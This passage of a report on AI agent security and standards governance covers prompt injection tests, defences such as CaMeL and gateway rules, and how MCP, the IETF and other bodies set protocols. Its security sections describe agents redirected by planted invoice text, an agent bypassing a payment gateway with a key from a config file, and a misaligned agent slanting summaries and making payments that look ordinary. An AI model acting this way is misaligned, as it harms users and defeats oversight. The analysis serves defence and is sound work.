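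*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the strongest recent test. In it, 16 AI agents shared notes while they searched for a working attack, with up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The goal was always a tool call that was unrelated to the user's task but not necessarily harmful, so the test measured whether a model ignores planted instructions, separately from whether it recognizes danger.

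Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, held out in 66 of the 100 scenarios. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose weights anyone can download, each held out in one. Results depended heavily on the attacker's ability. Gemini 4 Argon held out in every scenario for the first 150 attempts against three older Gemini models, but in only 87 against another copy of itself. A good score may therefore not hold against a better attacker. The researchers had switched off Google's separate filters for these tests, so a finished product may do better.

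Attacks are also more likely to succeed when the user's instructions leave more for the agent to decide. An agent told to "pay the week's invoices", for example, has to take the payee, account and amount from whatever is in the mail. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts tasks by how much the user leaves open. In its banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash agent succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the most open, 23.2% in the middle group and 13.9% when the user specified everything.

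### Recognizing bad text or restricting actions

Many defences try to recognize malicious text or train the model to ignore it. Narisetty and colleagues describe how researchers retested twelve of these defences. Attackers' reported success rates had been near zero against most of them, but exceeded 90% against most once the attackers knew the defence and adapted to it.

A gateway rule restricts what the agent can do, whatever the model has read. A fixed limit of 5,000 blocks a request for 6,000 even if an attacker has persuaded the agent to make it, so the attacker has to find a harmful action that the rule permits. The evidence for this approach is encouraging but thinner. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes for the task. With a small model as the agent, Progent cut the attackers' success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%.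 An attack designed to trick the rule-writing model did no better, at 2.6%, though the researchers tried only one such design and their company builds tools of this kind. With Progent, the agent completed 27% of its tasks under attack instead of 45%, and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

People can write the rules instead. *LivePI* (2026) added seven rules for its test environment to a ready-made set, and none of its attacks then succeeded. In a separate run of 123 ordinary tasks, the rules sent only eight of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one. *LivePI* reran its existing attacks, so it doesn't show how well the rules would work against an attacker who had studied them. The results do suggest that a few rules for a known environment can avoid sending people so many approval prompts that they stop reading them.

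### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a design from 2025, tracks the source of every value that an agent uses. For the invoice run it would work like this:

1. A planning model reads the employee's request but none of the mail. It writes a short program that finds the invoices, extracts each payee, account and amount, and makes the payments.
2. Another model, which has no tools, reads the mail and fills in the values.
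3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policy.

The planted instruction cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads it. This alone would not prevent the loss of the 4,200 euros, since the program already includes a payment to whatever account is on the invoice, and the attacker only has to supply the account number.

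The policy in step 4 must provide the remaining protection, for example by blocking any payment to an account number that came from the mail. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL blocking an altered recipient address in this way. Such a policy also blocks legitimate changes of bank account, so the company still needs its list of confirmed accounts. Tracking is more useful where no list could cover every possibility, such as when an agent must not send text from a confidential file to outsiders.

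Choi and colleagues confirmed that the policy matters. Without one, 25.0% of their false-data attacks on CaMeL succeeded. With CaMeL's normal policies, 23.1% still succeeded, because a bug removed some of the labels. In the strictest mode, which also tracks indirect influences, none did.

### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

CaMeL's planning model has to commit to a program before anyone has read the data, which suits some tasks much better than others. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it works. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such changes, such as a purchase where the shop unexpectedly asks for a login code. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on work that several agents do together. The table compares the share of tasks that agents completed.

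| Test | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo under attack, OpenAI's o3 (cited by Narisetty and colleagues) | 84% | 77% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.2, strictest mode (Choi and colleagues) | 86.5% | 36.5% |
| Industrial equipment tasks, GPT-5.5 (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| AgentDojo tasks split among agents, GPT-5.5 (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| AgentDojo tasks split among agents, GPT-4.1 (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 78.4% | 38.1% |
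| Open-ended tasks, GPT-4o (Li and colleagues) | 53.3% | 0% |

The tests differ in their tasks, models and settings, so the rows aren't directly comparable. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that stronger models tend to lose less, probably because they write better programs. But even a stronger model can't plan for a step that nobody could have foreseen. Li and colleagues' zero is partly due to their choice of tasks, and they used older models, but CaMeL scored zero with all four models in their main comparison. Paying invoices follows nearly the same steps every week, so it is one of the better candidates for CaMeL.

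CaMeL's protection also doesn't carry over automatically when one agent instructs another. In the accounts office, the payment agent treats a message from the accounts agent as its user's request. If the accounts agent copies invoice text containing a planted instruction into that message, the payment agent's planning model treats the instruction as legitimate. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness exists in nearly any such group of agents, even if each agent is secure alone. Their remedy is to send instructions and untrusted values separately, and to hide the values from the receiving agent's planning model.

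Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when each agent used it separately, and never with the remedy. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the interpreter can still miss some indirect influences and label an untrusted value as trusted. The delegation tokens that OAuth groups are working on don't solve this problem, because they record who passed authority to whom but not which parts of a message came from untrusted sources.

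### A gate binds only the calls that pass through it

All of these checks assume the agent can't bypass them. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation. Narisetty and colleagues trace it to a 1972 US Air Force study, which set three conditions for a program that enforces access rules: every access must go through it, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

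An agent that can run commands on the employee's computer might find a key for the bank in a configuration file and call the bank directly. The payment would not appear in the gateway's log.

The company can prevent this by controlling who holds which credential. If only the gateway has a credential that the payments server accepts, and only the payments server has one that the bank accepts, an agent that goes around the gateway can't get access to the payments server or the bank. This protects the bank account, but some harmful actions need no credential, such as posting the supplier list on a public website. To stop that, the company also has to restrict the agent's network connections and test the restrictions from the agent's machine. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during security tests, because a misconfiguration had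 connected the supposedly isolated tests to the internet.

### If the model itself has unwanted aims

A model might also pursue aims that its developers and users don't want, even if no one has planted text to attack it. NIST's January request for information (Federal Register, 2026) includes this among the security risks of agents. It notes that some organizations respond to agents' risks with least privilege (giving each program only the access it needs) and zero trust (checking every request, even from inside the organization).

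The five guarantees still apply when a model has its own aims, because none of them depends on the model. Such a model can't use a calendar token at the bank or sign with a key it can't reach. But some defences against prompt injection become much weaker. CaMeL treats its planning model as trusted, so a planner with unwanted aims could write a harmful program in response to an honest request. Filters that look for planted text wouldn't catch this, because no text was planted.

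The standards help the company to limit how much damage such a model can do. If the gateway allows ten payments a day of up to 5,000 euros each, and nobody notices a problem for 15 working days, the most the agent can misdirect is:

*5,000 × 10 × 15 = 750,000 euros*

The company can reduce this by lowering limits or reviewing payments sooner. If the gateway also checks each payment against a confirmed account and an open order, money can go only to suppliers the company already deals with, and the company could probably recover most of an overpayment.

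The audit trail helps staff find out which payments the agent made and on whose authority, and then withdraw its access. But someone has to read the records and recognize a problem. This is difficult if the payments look ordinary, and a capable model could make sure they all do.

The standards provide no assurance about what the agent does within its permissions. It could pay one supplier early every month and another late, and the payments would pass every check. It could also give the employee a slanted summary of a billing dispute, which no check would cover.

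## Who writes and controls the standards?

The accounts office chose its own payment limit of 5,000 euros, but it had no say in whether MCP clients may skip the confirmation prompt or whether a tool call has a field for the agent's reason. People at several standards bodies made those decisions, and each body decides differently.

### MCP and the Agentic AI Foundation

Anthropic controlled MCP until December 2025, when it handed the protocol to the newly launched Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation had 305 members by October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). In the previous quarter it gained seven Gold members (including Ant Group, the Royal Bank of Canada and the Gates Foundation), 33 Silver members and 18 Associates. Members' dues fund the work, and a governing board controls the budget and admits new projects.

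MCP's maintainers, not the foundation's board, decide what goes into the specification. Under the rules MCP already had when it joined the foundation, maintainers serve as individuals and no company has a reserved seat, so a company can't buy a vote on the specification by joining. Maintainers look after parts of the project, core maintainers set its direction, and lead maintainers can overrule both. The lead maintainers at the time of the move were David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, who created MCP at Anthropic, so its original designers kept the final say.

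Anyone may propose a change to MCP. According to the IETF's minutes, Paul Carleton of Anthropic told the OAuth group's June meeting that the project manages the number of proposals by publishing a list of priorities and putting no effort into proposals outside it. Each proposal also needs a maintainer or core maintainer to sponsor it.

Suppose a small developer wants a protocol to require that every tool call state the agent's reason. The developer can write the proposal and supply working code, but the proposal won't advance unless a maintainer adopts it. This rule protects the maintainers' time and ensures that someone with experience of the protocol supports each change. It also lets a small group block an idea without having to argue against it.

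### A2A

Google created the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets one agent hand a task to another. The Agentic AI Foundation accepted A2A in August. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) presents the move as protection from "single-vendor constraints" and says that the community will shape the roadmap.

*Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* (Trent, 2026) points out that A2A had belonged to the Linux Foundation since June 2025, so the main change from the move is that MCP and A2A are now both housed there.

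Companies have a more formal role in A2A than in MCP. Before the move, A2A's technical steering committee had members from eight companies: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. This made it hard for any one of them to dictate the protocol. But all eight sell technology to large organizations, and they may share interests that conflict with their customers'. For example, a customer may want to move its agents to a rival supplier easily, but none of the eight gains much from losing customers. More than 150 organizations back A2A, but that doesn't give them a vote on the protocol.

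### How the IETF turns a draft into a standard

The IETF has no members and no company seats. Anyone can join a mailing list or speak at a meeting, and participants speak as individuals, although employers usually pay for their time. A document passes through these stages:

1. Someone submits an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless its author renews it.
2. A working group may adopt the draft, and then the group controls the text.
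3. The group revises it until the chairs judge that there is "rough consensus".
4. The IETF invites comments from all its participants.
5. A steering group reviews the document, and any of its members can hold it up until someone resolves their objection.
6. The IETF publishes it as an RFC. Some RFCs set standards, while others only give information.

First-stage drafts can look more official than they are. *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)* (Yao and Liu, 2026) describes a protocol suite for communication between agents across the internet. Yao and Liu work at China Mobile and Alibaba Cloud, but their draft is only a proposal.

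The chairs judge rough consensus by whether the group has dealt with each serious objection, even if the objector remains unhappy, rather than by counting votes. One sound technical objection can outweigh a hundred people in favor, so a company can't win simply by sending more staff. The drawback is that the chairs have a lot of discretion, though participants who think the chairs have misjudged the consensus can appeal.

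The steering group consists of the IETF's chair and its area directors, who each oversee one field of work. A nominating committee selects them, according to a draft of the IETF's guidelines (IETF, 2024). The committee's voting members are volunteers drawn by lot, which makes it hard for a company to plan who will choose the directors.

### The July session on agent protocols

The IETF began discussing a group on communication between agents at a side meeting in Montreal in November 2025. About 125 people attended in person and a similar number joined online. The IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a post by one of the organizers, argues that a standard written by many parties usually spreads further than one from a single vendor. In March 2026 the IETF held a session to list existing efforts, with no plan to form a group, according to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To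 Agent List of efforts (catalist)* (2026).

On 23 July in Vienna, participants considered whether to form a working group called agentproto. Its proponents wanted a shared layer beneath MCP and A2A that would hold a long job together while agents join, pause, switch from text to voice or lose their connection. The chairs asked for a show of hands on eight questions, and the IETF's draft minutes give these results:

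| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
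| Will you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Will you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Three-quarters of those who took a side wanted a group with this charter, although most respondents had just rejected its scope. They may have wanted to start the group and correct the charter later, but the votes do not show which corrections they wanted. Stephen Farrell wanted a smaller scope and doubted that anyone had shown how to pass such complicated authorization information safely. Altanai Bisht objected that the charter excluded the behavioural security of agents, and Pamela Dingle suggested adding revocation.

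In the last two rows, more than three times as many people offered to write or review drafts as to implement the result, which is a warning sign for adoption. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities, which already handle sessions and context at scale, would rebuild their protocols on a new IETF layer. The timing was also awkward, because MCP was due to remove sessions from its own protocol five days later. However, Dapeng Liu reported that someone from MCP had suggested changes to the charter, which Liu took as a sign of willingness to cooperate.

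The IETF can't require the MCP or A2A projects to adopt anything, as the chairs told the meeting. *Agent Communication Protocols*, the request for the session, expects people who take part in both the IETF and those projects to coordinate the work.

The votes were not binding. The chairs took the results and the dispute over scope to a mailing list, and it is unclear whether the steering group has since approved a revised charter. Two documents suggest that the effort is still active. Another group's charter, approved in October, names agentproto as an example of a working group to coordinate with, and the IETF's agenda for the November audit session lists agentproto as related work.

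### A working group for agent discovery

That other group, DAWN, will standardize how a client finds agents and learns how to reach them. DAWN originally stood for Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named Entities, but after months of argument about scope it now stands for the narrower Discovery of Agents With Names.

In July the participants disagreed about how far discovery should reach. According to the IETF's record of the session, Jonathan Rosenberg called discovery across the whole internet unsolvable and wanted to limit the work to a single domain or organization. On 31 August Roman Danyliw, a member of the steering group, blocked the charter. The ballot on the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) shows that Danyliw asked what limit the phrase "within a local network, within an organization, or between organizations" set, since it seemed to exclude no case.

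The steering group approved a charter in October. The final text, the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), gives an example for each setting, such as finding all the agents in a shop. On the public internet, it covers only cooperating parties that already have a trust relationship. It excludes searching the wider internet, managing agents' identities and evaluating whom to trust. The accounts agent might one day use DAWN to find a supplier's billing agent, but the company would need another way to decide whether to trust that agent.

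DAWN also has competition. The Linux Foundation has taken in the Agent Name Service, a separate project for the identity and discovery of agents.

### Thirty-two drafts and too few readers

George Fletcher counted 32 drafts for the OAuth group that had appeared within six months. Seven dealt with delegation, and several sets of authors had independently chosen the abbreviation AIP. Fletcher said that even these 32 were more than one person could process, and that following the whole subject meant taking part in about six working groups. Fletcher had agreed to review one draft that turned out to have no substance, and asked how many of the others were AI-generated.

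The group discussed several remedies. Fletcher suggested a short set of criteria that a draft must meet before anyone spends time on it, and Dick Hardt proposed requiring authors to define the problem and explain why existing tools can't solve it. The chair said the group's existing documents would come first, and a new draft would need discussion on the mailing list and people willing to deploy it. More online meetings between the main ones would also help.

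These filters will probably remove most empty drafts, but they favour authors whose employers pay them to argue on mailing lists and can promise a deployment. A researcher with a sound idea and no product may find it as hard to get attention at the IETF as to find a sponsor at MCP.

In May the steering group considered a new charter for the OAuth group that includes extensions for automated agents working on behalf of users, according to comments on the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026). The wider charter would not add reviewers, and Fletcher warned that it would achieve little if "the same three people" still did all the work.

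Dividing the subject among groups may also leave some questions with no group responsible for them. The agentproto charter, for example, leaves identity to WIMSE and OAuth, whose credentials do not name a lasting owner. At the July session, Naveed Ihsanullah asked which group would deal with ownership, and the minutes record no answer.

### The OpenID Foundation, the W3C and NIST

At the OpenID Foundation, a working group writes a specification, the foundation publishes it for review, and its members vote on whether to approve it. AuthZEN's interface went through this process in January. Companies and individuals can join. Contributors must first sign an agreement about patents and copyright, which gives implementers some protection from later claims.

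The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes many of the web's standards, and its member organizations review them before publication. Some of its work on agents happens in community groups, which anyone can join for free and whose reports are not W3C standards. For example, the Semantic Agent Communication Community Group's draft charter covers identity, delegation and logs. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) finds less direct duplication between W3C and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) than one might expect, but also lists ISO, IEEE, OASIS and the ITU-T among the organizations working on AI standards. A small company can't follow all of these organizations, even if none of them duplicates another's work.

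NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agent security and identity. It also aims to strengthen US leadership in international standards bodies, so other countries have reason to see NIST as a competitor as well as a source of technical advice.

NIST decides what to publish. The people who sent more than 600 responses to its concept paper could influence that decision but had no vote. Galluzzo was due to explain in November how those responses had shaped a planned project to demonstrate identification and authorization for agents. NIST has joined the Agentic AI Foundation as an Associate member.

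### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

No law requires the accounts office to use MCP, OAuth or AuthZEN.

| Document | Who approves it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's July revision | MCP's maintainers | Voluntary, but needed to work with current MCP software |
| OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693) | The IETF's steering group | Voluntary standard |
| Draft on agents as workloads | The WIMSE group has adopted it | Work in progress |
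| AuthZEN's interface | The OpenID Foundation's members | Voluntary specification |
| NIST's concept paper and posts | NIST | Guidance |

A customer can make any of these binding by contract. If a large bank buys only from suppliers whose servers support Enterprise-Managed Authorization, its suppliers have to support that extension even though the specification makes it optional. A bank could also require compliance with an Internet-Draft, but that would be risky because the next version may differ.

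Governments have more buying power than any bank. Dutch public bodies, for example, must use certain listed open standards or explain why they don't, so adding the Dutch government's AuthZEN profile to that list would affect every supplier that wants public-sector business there. In the United States, federal agencies must follow some NIST standards, but not its concept papers or demonstration projects.

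Under US policy, agencies should also prefer "voluntary consensus standards" to rules written only for government. These standards come from bodies with open participation, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. The IETF fits this description better than MCP, whose lead maintainers can overrule everyone else. Agencies may still use MCP, but its governance could be an obstacle to writing the protocol into government rules.

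Law can also give a standard force indirectly, as the EU AI Act does with its presumption of compliance. Courts might treat following a common standard as evidence of reasonable care, although this is untested for agents. If the accounts office lost a supplier's money, for example, its lawyers could argue that it had followed the usual rules. In both cases, the people who wrote a voluntary standard would help define a legal duty, so it matters who they are.

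### Who employs the authors

Two of the central drafts on agents come almost entirely from companies that sell related products. The draft on agents as workloads is called "klrc" for short, after Kasselman, Lombardo, Rosomakho and Campbell, whose employers are in the IETF's attendance list for the July session.

| Draft | Authors' employers | What the companies sell |
|---|---|---|
| Agents as workloads (first four authors) | Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity | Identities for programs, cloud computing, network security, sign-in systems |
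| Authorization framework by Liu, Zhu and colleagues | Alibaba, Cisco, Okta | Cloud computing, network equipment, sign-in systems |

The same pattern appears in work on agent discovery. *Terminology for the Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named Entities (DAWN)* (Farrel, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has authors from a consultancy, China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom and Infoblox. *Problem Statement for the Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named Entities (DAWN)* (Akhavain, Moussa and King, 2026) has authors from Huawei Canada and the same consultancy. Infoblox sells products for managing the domain name system, which the DAWN group will consider as a basis for its protocol. The IETF's draft announcement, *Discovery of Agents With Names (DAWN)*, lists the group's two chairs as Farrel and Wes Hardaker, who works at Google.

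None of this shows that the designs are bad, since companies that sell identity systems employ many of the people who understand them. It is fairer to judge a standard by whether a customer can follow it without buying from the companies that wrote it. The workload draft makes this easier because it builds on SPIFFE, for which free software exists. The companies' bias is more likely to affect which problems they choose to solve. For example, an identity company will tend to treat a wrong payment as a question of who made the request, while the accounts office mainly needs a check on the supplier's bank account.

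### Who was in the room

The attendance list for the July session has 368 names. Huawei had 31 people there, Cisco 18 and China Mobile 16, together more than a sixth of the total. Anthropic had two and OpenAI one. All eight people who presented the proposal worked for Huawei, Cisco, Nokia, China Mobile or Alibaba. Many participants gave no affiliation, and the list does not show how anyone voted.

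Users had few representatives. One participant came from Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, and two came from a British online safety charity. Several worked for government bodies, including the European Commission and the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom. These officials can speak for the public, but some came from security agencies, whose interest in traceable agents may conflict with users' privacy.

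Small developers can attend, and the list includes many consultants and small firms. Their main obstacle is time, as it is for reviewers. A large company can send a different person to each of WIMSE, OAuth and DAWN, while an independent developer has to choose among them.

No organization known mainly for AI safety research appears on the list. This may be a reasonable division of work, since a session about keeping connections alive offers such researchers little. But the proposed charter put agents' behaviour out of scope, and the people with most reason to question that decision were largely absent. Safety researchers could contribute more to the audit work by explaining which details they need to investigate a misbehaving agent.

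The list includes large delegations from China, Europe and North America, but only a few people from Brazilian institutions and one from the Internet Society's Nigeria chapter. People who attend online avoid travel costs but still have to give up a working day. The Agentic AI Foundation's new Associates include universities in Brazil and India. The Gates Foundation also joined recently, and the Linux Foundation, in *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes the Gates Foundation to Help Expand the Benefits*, describes it as helping to spread the benefits of agents worldwide. It knows a good deal about the needs of poorer countries, but it is a US philanthropy, and the citizens of those countries did not choose it to speak for them.

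### The case for leaving it to implementers

The best defence of the present arrangement is that the people who build and run these systems know what can be deployed. A standard protects no one if no product supports it, even if its authors represented many interests. MCP's enterprise extension exists because companies complained about repeated consent prompts, a problem that a committee of outsiders might not have foreseen. At the July session, Eliot Lear cited an earlier IETF framework that arguably nobody ever deployed. Farrell wanted the group to wait until others had produced a working demonstration, and then fill any remaining gaps.

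This argument supports industry control, but it also counts against parts of the IETF's work. Only 42 people said they would implement the agentproto protocols, and the makers of the best-known agents had sent hardly anyone. MCP's maintainers have the stronger claim by the implementers' own test, because their protocol is already widely used.

But implementers know most about the problems that affect them. The supplier waiting for 4,200 euros never installed an agent and has no contract with the gateway's maker. The employees whose sick notes might end up in an audit log have no such contract either. An engineer can say whether a longer record or a shorter retention period is technically feasible, but not how to weigh the supplier's need for evidence against the employees' privacy.

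Standards bodies could bring in people from outside the industry without giving them control of the technical design. NIST already invites written comments from anyone, and writing one takes less time than following six working groups. MCP's maintainers could reserve some sponsorships for outside proposals, and the IETF could ask auditors and consumer groups to review a draft before its final call for comments. Maintainers could still reject unworkable proposals, but they would have to explain why.

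## Do early standards lock in weak designs?

It would matter less that a small group controls MCP if other people could easily correct the group's mistakes later. A well-known argument from economics gives reasons to doubt that they can:

1. Each user gains more from a protocol as more people adopt it. A payments server that supports MCP is useful because many clients support it too.
2. The cost of leaving a protocol grows with its installed base, meaning all the software, contracts and trained staff that depend on it.
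3. Designers make the basic choices early, before they know what attackers will do.
4. Weak choices therefore persist, even after people know of better ones.

The economists Paul David and Brian Arthur made this reasoning famous in the 1980s. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), David argued that typists learned the QWERTY keyboard because offices had it, and offices bought it because typists knew it, so August Dvorak's supposedly faster layout never caught on. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur showed mathematically that if each adopter makes a technology more attractive to the next, a few chance early decisions can settle which technology wins, and the winner may not be the better one.

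A simple formula, adapted from Arthur's, shows how this could trap the accounts office. Suppose someone offers a safer protocol than MCP. The company gains by moving only if

*s > v × (a − b) + c*

Here *s* is what the extra safety is worth to the company, *v* is the value of each tool it can reach, *a* and *b* are the numbers of tools that support MCP and the new protocol, and *c* is the cost of moving. If the safety is worth 30,000 euros, each tool is worth 2,000, MCP reaches 20 tools, the new protocol reaches four, and moving costs 10,000, the right-hand side is 42,000 euros, so the company stays with MCP. If all 20 tools supported the new protocol, the company would pay 10,000 euros to move and gain safety worth 30,000. But the tools' makers have little reason to support the new protocol until their customers use it.

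### The reply from Liebowitz and Margolis

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think harmful lock-in is much rarer than this suggests. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they re-examined the evidence for the Dvorak keyboard. The best-known tests, from the US Navy during the Second World War, had poor controls, and Dvorak, who served in the Navy, may have run them. A more careful government study in 1956 found no benefit in retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard.

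Liebowitz and Margolis later set a stricter test for lock-in. They count a bad outcome as a failure only if people knew of a better option at the time and the benefit of switching would have exceeded the cost. In such cases someone usually has a reason to organize the switch, such as a vendor that can profit by paying its first customers' switching costs.

That incentive is weaker for an open protocol, because nobody collects the profits from a safer MCP. Unlike QWERTY, however, MCP has maintainers who can change the protocol for everyone at once.

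### What MCP's maintainers corrected

The first version of MCP, dated 5 November 2024, set no authorization standard for remote servers. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, attribute this to MCP's origins as a tool for connecting programs on one computer. The revision of 26 March 2025 added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1, according to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

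A flaw in the March framework forced every MCP server to act as an authorization server too, because clients looked for the authorization server's details at the MCP server's own address. Eight days later, Parecki (2025) explained in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP* that OAuth had always allowed the two to be separate, and that a nearly finished IETF standard would let an MCP server point to an authorization server elsewhere. PayPal had already found a workaround, in which its MCP server presented itself as an authorization server but immediately sent users to PayPal's normal sign-in page.

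A group that included people from Anthropic and Microsoft drafted a proposal for the separation. The practical reason, according to den.dev's *Improving The Model Context Protocol Authorization Spec*, is that the March text left developers to build OAuth flows from scratch, although most are not security experts. The maintainers made the change in the 18 June 2025 revision. Model Context Protocol (2025) also lists a new requirement that clients name the server a token is for.

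In November 2025 the maintainers recommended that clients identify themselves with client ID metadata documents (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In July 2026 they added the issuer check against mix-up attacks, tied each client's credentials to one authorization server, and deprecated dynamic registration (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| Weakness | Entered the specification | Correction | Time taken |
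|---|---|---|---|
| No authorization standard | November 2024 | OAuth framework, March 2025 | Under 5 months |
| MCP server had to act as authorization server | March 2025 | Separation, June 2025 | 12 weeks |
| Clients did not have to name the server a token was for | March 2025 | Requirement to name it, June 2025 | 12 weeks |
| Reliance on dynamic registration | March 2025 | Alternative recommended, November 2025; deprecation, July 2026 | 8 and 16 months |
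| No defence against mix-ups | March 2025 | Issuer check, July 2026 (still partly optional) | 16 months |

These corrections were fast by the standards of internet protocols. They also cast doubt on the claim that designers choose badly because they don't yet know the threats. Researchers had described mix-up attacks on OAuth in 2016, and the IETF had standardized the parameter for naming a token's server in 2020 and the issuer field in 2022. MCP's designers could have included both in March 2025 but adopted them only later.

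Dynamic registration fits the lock-in argument better. Willison (2025) quotes the engineer Kenton Varda as saying that practically nobody had implemented it before MCP. In April 2025, Parecki warned that it left no record of who developed a client, and suggested using a web address as the identifier instead, as the social network Bluesky did. By then MCP was already recommending dynamic registration, and operators implemented it. Zhou and colleagues found signs of it on 1,118 of 2,428 servers that used OAuth. Under MCP's rules, the maintainers can't remove it before 28 July 2027, 28 months after they introduced it. It is hard to blame them entirely, since Parecki's alternative was only an early draft when they chose dynamic registration.

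Software already in use outside MCP can weaken a correction to the protocol, as happened with the issuer check. Model Context Protocol's *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* explains that the maintainers recommended sending the issuer's name, rather than requiring it, because not every authorization server does so.

### What they left alone

Authorization has been optional in every revision of the Model Context Protocol since March 2025. Zhou and colleagues say OAuth has been mandatory since that revision, but Model Context Protocol (2025) describes authorization as optional, and so does the July 2026 text. The main flow still uses bearer tokens and still doesn't cover local servers.

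The difficulty of switching is one possible explanation. A rule that every remote server must authenticate its callers would put thousands of existing servers in breach. But the maintainers have broken existing software for other reasons. In March 2025 they added a way to send several requests in one batch, and in June they removed it without a warning period. In July 2026 they removed sessions, although the Model Context Protocol project was reporting close to half a billion downloads a month of its official software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code developers use to build clients and servers. Developers who ran large services had asked for sessions to be removed.

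So the maintainers can make changes that take a lot of work when enough implementers want them. Authorization has probably stayed optional mainly because few implementers want to require it. They can reasonably argue that a server offering weather forecasts or public documentation has nothing to protect, and that a sign-in page would put people off. A narrower rule could exempt such servers by requiring authorization only for remote tools that change something or return private data, such as those on a payments server.

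### What is running on the internet

A better specification does nothing for a server whose operator never updates it. Three surveys from 2026 measured what public MCP servers do.

| Survey | Date | Servers | No authentication | Static key or token | OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 | 40.55% | 29.00% | 30.45% |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 414 | – | – | 8.2% |
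| Aleinikov | Published December 2026 | 8,774 | 53% | – | – |

Zhou and colleagues collected 28,715 addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices. They sent each one MCP's opening message and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found only one mistake. Anyone can call the tools on a server with no authentication. Most of the unauthenticated servers that the team examined in detail were tests or demonstrations, but one, which its owner had meant for internal use, gave access to more than 5,000 customer records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

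In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) confirmed 640 servers from 11 sources and tested the behaviour of 414. Of those, 91.8% did not use OAuth. This figure is not comparable with the 40.55% because a server without OAuth may still require a key. Servers open to anyone are also easier to test, which may have raised the share. Padilla found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting and 687 tools that could run operating system commands with no access control.

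The newest figure is the least reliable. It comes from *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026), a post on a personal engineering blog that uses data from a directory of MCP servers. The two samples came from different places, so the rise from 40.55% to 53% does not show that security is getting worse.

Surveys that rely on automated security scanners deserve even more caution. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) discusses a July study in which existing scanners flagged 96.89% of 64,611 servers as risky. The researchers concluded that those warnings were unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk group. It is much easier to establish whether a server asks for a credential than whether its code is risky, so the figures in the table are more reliable.

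All of these surveys count servers rather than use, so a weekend experiment counts as much as a payments service with a thousand business customers. Padilla found that 41.6% of the 464 servers confirmed in one round had disappeared about 72 hours later. Weighting servers by use would probably lower the share with no authentication.

The rapid turnover also weakens the lock-in argument, because a server that lasts three days isn't part of an installed base that holds a standard back. If old servers were the main problem, new ones would mostly use OAuth, which had been in the specification for 16 months when Padilla ran the tests. It seems more likely that many developers skip authorization because it is optional in MCP and takes extra work. In that case the weakness comes from the default, which the maintainers could change without asking anyone to abandon MCP.

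Servers that do use OAuth often use it badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them in depth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Many could let an attacker take over a user's account. The team selected only servers that supported dynamic registration, and 96.6% had flaws in it, so the share among all OAuth servers must be lower. The other servers often could not be tested from outside, for example because a company restricted access, and they may be better protected.

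### How many have moved to the July revision?

There seems to be no public count of MCP feature use. The MCP project can't supply one because it has no shared system for measuring which features people use, according to its *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy*.

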